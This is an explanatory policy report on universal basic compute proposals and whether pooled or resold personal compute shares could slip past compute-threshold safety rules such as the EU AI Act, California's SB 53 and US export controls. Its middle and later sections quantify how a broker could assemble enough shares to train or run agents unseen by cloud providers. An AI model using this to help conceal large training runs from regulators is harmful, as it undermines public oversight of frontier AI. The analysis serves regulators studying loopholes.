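# Would Individual Compute Entitlements Be Pooled or Resold Around Safety Thresholds?

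## What is a compute entitlement, and who has proposed one?

A compute entitlement gives everyone in a population a recurring personal right to an amount of computing power or AI service. The idea is part of a wider debate about how to share the gains from AI if machines take over much of people's paid work. The best-known version is universal basic compute, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024. In his version, people could sell their share. This matters for AI safety policy because some safety rules identify the largest AI projects by how much computing they use, and a buyer could in principle combine small shares from millions of people into a large amount.

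Compute is the processing that computer chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI model uses compute at two stages. Training builds the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Companies that offer language models usually measure and bill inference in tokens, which are snippets of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one.

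A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, familiar from banking, require a provider to identify its customers and, in stricter forms, the people who own or control them.

In this report, the holder is the person who receives an entitlement, and the issuer is the state or company that grants it. A broker buys, borrows or manages many holders' entitlements. Pooling means putting many entitlements under one party's control, with or without payment.

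### Altman's proposal and its revision

Altman earlier favored cash as a response to job losses. He became interested in universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in 2016. The technology site TechSpot reported that an experiment he backed paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. By March 2024, he was predicting in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that compute, or computing power, will be "the currency of the future".

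Two months later, on the All-In podcast, he combined the two ideas and wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income. Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 being a future OpenAI model) and could use it, resell it or donate it to somebody doing cancer research. TechSpot noted that he never gave further details.

In the same conversation, Altman said he wanted an international agency to test the most powerful AI systems for safety. To spare start-ups the burden, he was willing to limit the testing to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or $100 billion. He did not connect this threshold with the resale of compute, which came up a few minutes later.

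Altman gave the fullest public version in July 2025, in *#599* (2025), an episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast This Past Weekend. He imagined a world that could generate 20 quintillion tokens a year, a figure he said he was making up. Twelve quintillion would go to the ordinary market, and the other eight quintillion would be divided equally among the world's 8 billion people. He put each share at 1 trillion tokens, but the division gives 1 billion, or about 2.7 million a day. That is still more text than anyone could read, so a holder would have plenty left over unless software agents working in the background used it. Altman presented pooling as one of the idea's attractions, saying that holders could sell their tokens or "pool ours together" for an art project. He also called the proposal a crazy idea, and maybe a bad one, that somebody should think about more.

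He preferred it to cash because it would give people agency. He told Von that a monthly cheque from an economy that AI runs would not feel good and would not be good for people. He wanted an ownership share in whatever AI creates, so that he would take part in something that grows in value, and he called this "universal basic wealth". He also allowed for a different outcome, in which everyone gets a very capable model for free and access alone makes people richer, regardless of who owns the machines.

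In 2026 Altman moved further from cash and became vaguer about compute. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, traces the change to a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, in which Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments were sufficient on their own. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, had already leaned towards equities. According to Weeks, it proposes a Public Wealth Fund, through which all citizens would share in the gains from AI, and, separately, a "Right to AI" modelled on access to electricity and the internet. The paper therefore separates ownership from use, which the 2024 idea had combined.

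### What a holder could hand over

"Compute or equities" could mean many things, and even "a slice of compute" could describe several different goods. Holders can sell only what the issuer gives them, so the form of the entitlement largely determines what a broker could do with it.

The first kind of entitlement is an allowance of tokens on a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and is used over the internet. The holder never possesses the chips or a copy of the model. If the issuer permits transfers, the holder can transfer the tokens to someone else. Otherwise, the holder can only share access to the account or submit another person's request and forward the answer. A buyer can use the tokens for inference on that provider's models, under that provider's rules, but not to run their own training job. The tokens can still contribute to training indirectly, because text that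 one model writes can serve as training data for another.

Hours on rented chips are a more flexible good. Cloud companies already sell them. The customer gets remote control of a machine in a data centre for a set time and can run any program on it. A holder could pass on the reservation or the login credentials. The chips would stay in the data centre, but the buyer could use them to train a new model as well as run an existing one. Unused hours can't be saved, so a holder with no program to run has good reason to sell them in advance.

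If the entitlement is ownership of hardware, a holder who keeps a chip at home can ship it to a buyer. The owner of a chip in a data centre, where most AI chips are used, can transfer the title or lease the chip out. Since a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, most people would probably own a fraction of one, and would again be selling a legal claim. Either way, a single sale can transfer years of computing, which the issuer cannot get back by stopping next month's grant.

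A financial claim on compute income gives its holder money earned by someone else's chips. The holder can transfer the right to future payments, along with any votes attached to it, without transferring any computation. A buyer who collected a million such claims might gain a say in how a company runs its data centres, but would still have to buy computing time like any other customer. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is similar, but collective. According to Diamandis (2026) in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would seed the fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. No individual can sell these shares while they stay in the fund.

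Only chip hours and hardware would directly give a buyer the means to train a large model. Altman's worked example uses tokens, and his later remark about equities suggests financial claims, while the words "in compute" could mean any of the other forms. Whether universal basic compute has anything to do with training thresholds depends on which form it takes, and Altman, its best-known advocate, has not chosen one.

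### Its rivals

Compute is a latecomer among the proposals for sharing out the gains from AI. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can; they include physical work by robots.) Both work at the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell as its head of economics. Their list has four main entries:

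- Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash.
- Universal basic services: the government gives everyone free public services that cover all basic needs, including food and housing.
- Universal basic capital: the government gives people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI firms, and they live off the dividends.
- Sovereign wealth funds: the government owns the capital and distributes what it earns.

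Universal basic compute is easily confused with universal basic capital, which has the same initials, UBC. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines universal basic capital as a right to a share of capital income. It justifies this right on the grounds that if AI eventually performs every essential task, capital's share of all income tends towards 100% and differences in people's skills stop affecting inequality.

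Trammell and Ho argue that these schemes differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital, beyond the income from it. Basic income gives citizens very little, because they only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign fund gives them somewhat more, since the state can also act as a shareholder. Basic capital lets citizens vote their own shares and collect their own dividends, even if the company moves abroad. Citizens have the most control in a deliberately extreme case, where each owns some of the machinery itself, fitted with a device to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

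The argument for a compute entitlement is that workers have had political weight partly because they could strike, and a population living on transfers would have nothing to withhold. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled, whose labour the market values little, and nothing rules out doing so indefinitely.

They then treat the matter as a version of the old question of whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Cash lets people choose, but they list three standard reasons for an in-kind benefit, which is a good, a service, or a voucher for one. People may choose badly out of habit or short-sightedness. Their choices may affect others, as when ownership of powerful machines becomes concentrated. And the state may be able to provide the good or service more cheaply in bulk.

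Trammell and Ho do not discuss universal basic compute, and it has no single place in their scheme. Free tokens resemble a public service, personally owned chips are close to the machinery with a switch in their scheme, and a claim on compute income is basic capital. Chip hours fall somewhere between, since the holder decides what the machine does for an hour but never owns it. The food stamp comparison still fits, and it shows why resale matters. A food stamp that anyone may legally sell is nearly cash, and a freely saleable compute entitlement would likewise be a sort of cash payment whose value moves with the price of computing.

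### Should holders be able to sell?

The simplest argument for resale is that compute doesn't help someone who needs something else. As Weeks puts it in defending cash benefits, "You can't pay rent with compute." A right to sell addresses at least that objection. Resale also fits Altman's general outlook. He said on the All-In podcast that people given money would make good decisions and the market would do the rest.

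A ban on transfers could also waste compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that compute is rivalrous, meaning that a chip busy with one job cannot do another, and that an allocation helps only where people have the skill to use it. Most people could find some use for a chatbot, but far fewer could use an hour on a bare chip, and the hour may go unused if they aren't allowed to pass it on. Altman's cancer example also depends on being able to transfer compute, since a rule against all transfers would stop gifts to a laboratory as well as sales.

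But the 2024 study also supports the opposing case. It found that nonprofit and academic projects often struggle to get computing time because they are bidding against much richer organisations. In an open market for entitlements, those organisations would presumably outbid them again, and a scheme meant to spread AI capacity could end up giving it to the companies that already had most of it. The sellers would benefit from the money, but they would be left with the monthly cheque that Altman told Von was not enough.

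Resale weakens two of Trammell and Ho's three reasons for giving benefits in kind. If people undervalue AI because they don't yet know what it can do for them, they will also sell their share too cheaply. If society gains from many people using compute, each sale to a large buyer reduces that gain. Resale does not weaken the third reason, bulk purchasing, because a state that buys wisely saves money whoever ends up using the compute. The safety objection is a special case of the argument about effects on others. The buyer and seller may both be satisfied, but everyone else bears the risk from what the buyer does with a large number of shares.

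Resale could be restricted without being banned. Trammell and Ho mention that even a cash scheme might stop people from borrowing against future payments, as American law does with social security, and that a capital scheme might limit the sale of assets. A compute scheme could similarly let people sell this month's tokens but not the next ten years' worth. A broker would then have to keep finding willing sellers, whereas if people could sell years of tokens at once, the broker would need each seller to agree only once.

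Weeks also objects that a compute allowance from a private company makes people its customers, whereas a tax-funded benefit treats them as citizens who can vote to change it. A right to sell the allowance does not meet this objection, because a token is still worth only what its issuer will honour.

### Calls for public access in 2026

Several proposals made in 2026 do not involve Altman's company. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, asks Congress to guarantee every American a minimum level of token access. The Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers, and each person would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers, or from the existing fund that subsidises broadband. Frazier gives the example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in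 Laredo, Texas. Her landlord, insurer and biggest competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot cuts out after five exchanges. Frazier thinks Altman's version deserves exploring but would leave too much control with a single private company. In Frazier's design, tokens are meant to be spent, and people have a choice because they can switch providers.

Writing from Britain, O'Malley (2026) worries in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* that the amount of intelligence a person can apply to a task will depend on what they can pay. He is a heavy user whose $20-a-month ChatGPT plan regularly locks him out for hours or days, and he cannot comfortably afford the $100 plan with five times the allowance. He would be a likely buyer of other people's entitlements, because if everyone in his street received the same number of tokens, he would run out and most of his neighbours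 probably would not.

South Korea has gone furthest in practice. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that the government opened bidding in July for a free chatbot and a public-service agent, which are to run until 2030 and use domestic models for at least half of the service. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) reported that the government chose three consortia in August, with a trial version due in September. Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, says the full service is due in December 2026 and that no other country "has attempted anything close". Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reports doubts about the cost of so many tokens and the efficiency of the models.

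The Korean programme is universal, but it gives people a service, not a personal amount of compute they could trade. Where everyone has unlimited use of the same chatbot, no resident needs to buy another's share. As of early December 2026, no country runs a scheme that gives every resident a fixed amount of compute and lets them sell it.

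## What do compute thresholds and customer checks actually count?

Whether pooled shares could avoid a safety rule depends on what the rule counts. The European Union, California and New York count the computing operations used to train a single model and put duties on whoever trained it. Know-your-customer rules apply to a cloud company's customers. American export rules apply to chips and the data centres that house them. A million small shares combined into one training run would count in full under some of these rules and might go unnoticed under others.

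### Rules that count the training of a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose a systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, describes the duties that follow. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

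The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says the EU total covers all the work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). So if a broker collected people's tokens and used them to write training data, that compute should count towards the EU total of the model trained on it, even though nobody had transferred any chip time.

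Erben and colleagues describe two ways of estimating the total. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

The parameter-based method estimates training compute from the finished model. For an ordinary language model, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) per token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. This formula doesn't depend on who supplied the chips, so the result is the same whether a developer bought its computing from a million people or owned a data centre.

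California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A buyer who used each month's new shares to train the same model further would therefore be adding to a single running total.

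The duties under SB 53 fall on developers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage.

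New York's RAISE Act will apply much the same test from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would align it with California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

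Before it was amended, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The cost test would have been awkward to apply to pooled entitlements, since it is unclear what a donated or subsidised share costs. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. It uses annual revenue of $500 million, rather than compute cost, to identify the largest developers, which carry the heaviest duties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). California uses the same revenue threshold.

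A cooperative that trained a model on donated compute shares could pass 10^26 operations with hardly any revenue, and the revenue threshold would then leave it with only the lighter duties of a small developer. Such cases are ordinarily rare, because a company that can afford a training run of that size tends to have a large income, or at least large investors, but a compute entitlement could make them more common.

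The US federal government set the first legal threshold of this kind in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, regardless of who was using them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

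No federal law has since displaced the state ones, despite several attempts. Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order to that end a month later. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding the states will take a bipartisan deal. One House member from each party released a draft of such a deal, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

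Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on EPIC, which has opposed every federal move of this kind since December 2025. For now, California's law stands, and New York's is due to take effect within weeks.

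### Rules on customers, chips and data centres

No law in force requires cloud companies to find out who is behind a large training run. The United States came close in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. These companies would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control an account or asset held in another's name. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could lead to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

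The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty, and the rule appears to have remained a proposal. Even in force, it would have done little about pooling within the United States, because the checks were designed for foreign customers and most would not have applied to an American broker buying shares from other Americans.

SB 1047, a broader California bill and a forerunner of SB 53, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 has no equivalent duty, so under current California law the developer, not the cluster operator, has to come forward.

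Customer checks have instead entered American law through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Under an early example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, cloud providers who risked assisting a violation were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the rule. Since January 2026, officials have been willing to consider some chip sales to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists know-your-customer checks and remote-access safeguards among the conditions for approval.

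The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre could therefore rent chips remotely to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

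A new rule closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

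"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. TPP measures speed, whereas the EU and state thresholds count total operations. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16 bits, a common setting for training, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips running constantly at that speed would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of a chip's top speed. The export rule can therefore apply to a site much too small to train a model on California's scale in a reasonable time. It also applies from the first day of service, before any total has built up.

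According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold applies to the total computing power of a single data centre or of several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unit. It is less clear whether the rule also combines computing power across customers. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent company, which could mean that each company is counted separately. Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" in the plural, and suggests that the industry consider commenting on how the total is calculated.

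Suppose a Chinese company obtained computing power through many individuals' accounts at one of these sites. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers "direct or indirect access", so using many accounts would not by itself make the arrangement lawful. But the licence requirement depends on what the supplier or operator knows. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to look. The rule also calls for data centres to investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This is already hard with a few hundred corporate customers. With a million individual holders, each with a genuine identity and a genuine right to an account, checking names would reveal very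 little about who was directing the work.

### What a million sellers would change

The table sets out what each rule counts and how pooling would affect it.

| Rule | What it adds up | Who must act | If the compute comes from many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute used to develop one model, above 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider | It all counts |
| California's SB 53 | Compute used to train and later modify one model, above 10^26 operations | The developer | It all counts |
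| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | The developer | It all counts |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Compute used to train one model; separately, the speed of a cluster | The developer; the cluster's owner | It all counts for the model; the cluster's size stays the same |
| January 2024 cloud proposal | One foreign customer's purchases | The cloud company | The broker is visible only if checks reach the beneficial owner |
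| November 2026 chip rule | Speed of computing supplied to Chinese companies at one site or linked sites | The chip supplier or data centre operator | It counts if the supplier or operator knows who is behind the accounts |

Income tax works in a similar way. An American freelancer owes tax on everything she earns, but a client has to report its payments to the tax authority only above a certain amount. If she has one large client, the authority learns about her income from both her and the client. She owes the same tax if she earns the same total from a thousand small clients who each pay her less than that amount, but none of them has to report the payments.

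Under the EU, California and New York laws, a developer who trains a model on compute bought from a million people still has a duty to report, because the laws count the total compute used to train the model. An honest developer would therefore file the same notice with or without pooling. But pooling can remove a second source of information, the cloud company. A single company that rents out a huge block of chips for months has some idea of what the customer is doing. If the same work arrives through many people's accounts, perhaps at several companies, each company may see only small customers.

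This matters because the model-based laws rely heavily on developers to report themselves. Erben and colleagues divide the job of checking developers into confirming the amount of compute a developer has declared and confirming that nobody has carried out an undeclared training run. Pooling does little to hinder the first, since a regulator who already knows about a model can estimate its compute from its size and training data. The second is much harder. The possible checks they list include protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of large computing clusters. Of these two, only monitoring depends on seeing where the computing takes place, so an employee could still report an undeclared run even if the compute came from a million sellers.

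Rules that count by customer or by site have a more basic problem, because pooling can change the count itself. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below that line, which is a crime known as structuring. In AI, compute structuring means splitting or altering a computing job so that it escapes a threshold. If a rule counted only each customer's purchases, a broker who used holders' accounts would get the effect of structuring without splitting anything, because the issuer would already have divided the compute into small shares.

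The duty itself can also be uncertain, because all three model-based laws assume that somebody can be called the provider or developer. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That definition is easy to apply to a broker who buys shares and runs the training job. It would be harder to apply to thousands of holders who lent their shares to a joint project with no company in charge, although somebody would still have to write the training program and decide when to run it.

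### How well does training compute track danger?

All this assumes that a large training run is worth noticing. Critics of compute thresholds have good reasons to doubt how well training compute tracks risk, and supporters accept most of those reasons.

One reason is that training keeps getting more efficient. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. If that rate held for three years, or four doublings, a model that once needed 10^26 operations, California's threshold, could be matched with a sixteenth as many. That is about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

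Another is that developers increasingly improve models in ways other than lengthening pre-training, the first stage of training. Erben and colleagues point to synthetic data and to models that spend more computing on reasoning while they answer a question, and conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Inference done for a model's users doesn't count towards these thresholds. A broker who pooled a vast number of tokens and used them to run thousands of AI agents on a harmful task would not have trained a model, so would owe no report under any of the three laws. For a token entitlement of the kind Altman described, this may be the more realistic worry.

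In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation.

Defenders of thresholds can argue that they only have to be a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that crossing one should trigger closer scrutiny, such as tests of what the model can do, and that lawmakers should keep updating the number. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem of efficiency,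 at least while the most advanced models also use the most compute. It is a weaker answer to the problem of pooled tokens, because the model being used may already have passed through the filter when its developer trained it.

Another advantage of compute thresholds, according to both studies, is that they fall on rich companies and spare universities and small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Compute entitlements could weaken this advantage. If everyone received free compute and could give it away, a group with very little money could in principle reach the threshold. A charity that pooled donated shares for cancer research might then have the duties of a frontier developer, and regulators could no longer assume they already knew who was able to train a frontier model.

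## How many people's shares would a large training run need?

Whether a group with little money could reach a compute threshold depends on how many people would have to hand over their shares. The arithmetic starts with one chip. Nvidia's H100, which serves as the usual unit for measuring AI computing, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. No training run gets that much out of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable assumption for a well-run job is 40% of the peak. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 running all year does:

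10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

A chip-year is one chip running for a year. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 chip-years, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000.

Nobody knows how big a personal share would be. If each person got a hundredth of an H100, or about 88 hours of one chip per year, a broker would need 80,000 people's shares to reach the EU threshold in a year and 800,000 to reach California's. If each person got a thousandth, or just under nine hours a year, the broker would need ten times as many people's shares.

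Few developers would want to wait a year. Finishing in 100 days takes 3.65 times as many chips at once, or about 2,900 for the EU threshold and 29,000 for California's. It also takes 3.65 times as many people if holders receive their hours at a steady rate, because a broker can then collect only 100 days' worth from each of them. If holders can spend a whole year's hours whenever they like, the original number of people is enough.

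| Each person's share | 10^25 FLOP in a year | 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 10^26 FLOP in a year | 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of an H100 | 80,000 people | 290,000 | 800,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1/1,000 of an H100 | 800,000 people | 2.9 million | 8 million | 29 million |

The 100-day columns assume the steady trickle.

Other reasonable assumptions about the chip would change these figures modestly, and far less than a different share size would. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed. A developer who got 30% of the peak speed would need about a third fewer people if it trained at 8 bits, or a third more if it trained at 16 bits.

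A final training run is also only part of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A group copying a published recipe could skip much of this work, but a group trying to build something new might need more than twice as many sellers as the table shows.

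### How big could a share be?

The world's supply of chips sets an upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Data centres take time to install chips, so perhaps 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation is slower than Epoch AI assumes.

Dividing 16 million chips equally among 8 billion people would give each person one five-hundredth of a chip, or about 17 hours a year on one chip. This would leave no chips for other users, including the companies that now use them to run chatbots and choose advertisements. Giving everyone a hundredth of a chip would have required five times as many chips as were running, while giving everyone a thousandth would have required half of them.

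Altman's hypothetical example, which set aside 40% of the world's tokens for the public, gives a more moderate figure. Forty percent of 16 million chips, divided among everyone, is about 1/1,250 of a chip each. A broker would then need shares from about 1 million people to reach the EU threshold and about 10 million to reach California's.

These numbers will change as the world's stock of AI compute grows, because the thresholds are fixed in law until somebody changes them. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and expects something similar in 2026. If it kept tripling and the public kept 40% of it, the 10 million people needed for 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 million by the end of 2026 and to fewer than 400,000 by the end of 2028. Two more triplings after 2026 is a lot to assume, since spending on chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year. Even with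 slower growth, an entitlement defined as a fraction of the world's compute would become easier to pool each year, while one defined as a fixed number of chip-hours would not.

A single rich country could give each person a larger share. Giving each of about 340 million Americans a thousandth of a chip would take 340,000 H100s, roughly what one of the largest data centres holds today. Giving each a hundredth would take 3.4 million, about twice the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If each person had a hundredth of a chip, a broker could reach California's threshold in a year by signing up about one American in 425.

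OpenAI's chips, running at 40% of their peak performance, could do the same amount of computing in less than two days. So even a broker with 800,000 sellers would be small compared with the leading companies. The pool would matter to a regulator mainly if it were used for the only large training run that nobody had reported.

### A share paid in tokens

Tokens work out differently. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six in training, where the other four go on working out how to adjust the model. (Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total.) Suppose each person gets 10 million tokens a year on a model with 100 billion active parameters:

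2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

The tokens of 5 million people add up to 10^25 FLOP, and those of 50 million people to 10^26. But a buyer can't use them for a training run, because all of that computation is used to run the provider's model.

Altman's own figure, 1 billion tokens a year, was much higher than 10 million. Generating that many tokens on the same model would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, more than a hundredth of an H100 does in a year. For 8 billion people, that comes to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about eight times what all 16 million chips could have done in a year. His example therefore needs either many more chips or much smaller models.

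Pooled tokens can run a large number of AI agents, which the training thresholds don't cover. A million people with 10 million tokens each have 10 trillion between them. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second, day and night, uses about 3.2 billion a year, so the pool could keep about 3,000 agents working all year. With Altman's larger allowance, the same million people could keep 300,000 going. A broker who wanted to run agents would need far fewer sellers than one who wanted to train a model, and would have no use for bare chips.

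### What would it cost to rent instead?

A prospective buyer of shares would compare their cost with the cost of renting chips. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 800 chip-years, or about 7 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million and 10^26 about $207 million.

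In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost between $19 million and $25 million.

It is also hard to tell which way prices are heading. In May, Epoch AI reported that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in late November, while EconoTimes' figures had the H100 price rising slightly in roughly the same weeks. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work per hour.

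At the same price, a share of one hundredth of an H100 would earn its holder about $258 a year, or $22 a month. A thousandth would earn about $26 a year, or $2 a month. Plenty of people would sell their share for $22 a month, but most would probably sell for $2 a month only if it took a single tap on a phone.

### When would a broker gain?

A broker has to pay holders, and also has to find them, sign them up, pay them and replace the ones who drop out. Against this, the broker gets computing that would otherwise cost the market price. Some buyers might also pay extra so that nobody can connect them with the work. Pooling is worthwhile only if:

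price paid to holders + cost of collecting < market price + value of not being identified

Each term is in dollars per chip-hour. For an ordinary buyer, the last term is zero, so the broker has to buy below the market price. This may be possible because one person's share, 88 hours of one chip scattered over a year, is of little use to anyone training a model. Thousands of shares combined into a block are worth much more per hour than a single share, and a broker could profit from the difference.

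The weak point of pooling is the cost of collecting shares, because most of it depends on the number of holders rather than the number of hours. Suppose it costs $10 per holder per year. If each share is a hundredth of a chip, that adds 11 cents per chip-hour, and a broker could pay holders up to $2.84 and still break even. If each share is a thousandth of a chip, it adds $1.14, and holders would have to accept about $1.81, a 39% discount. They might accept that, since people who sell their food benefits have taken deeper discounts. But the broker would need 800,000 holders to obtain the computing power that a cloud company will rent out under one contract for about $21 million.

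An official exchange would bring the cost of collecting hours close to zero if holders could offer them easily and buyers could order them in bulk. Competition among buyers would push the price paid to holders up towards the market price. Pooling would then be easy and very common, but no cheaper than renting, and the exchange would record who bought what.

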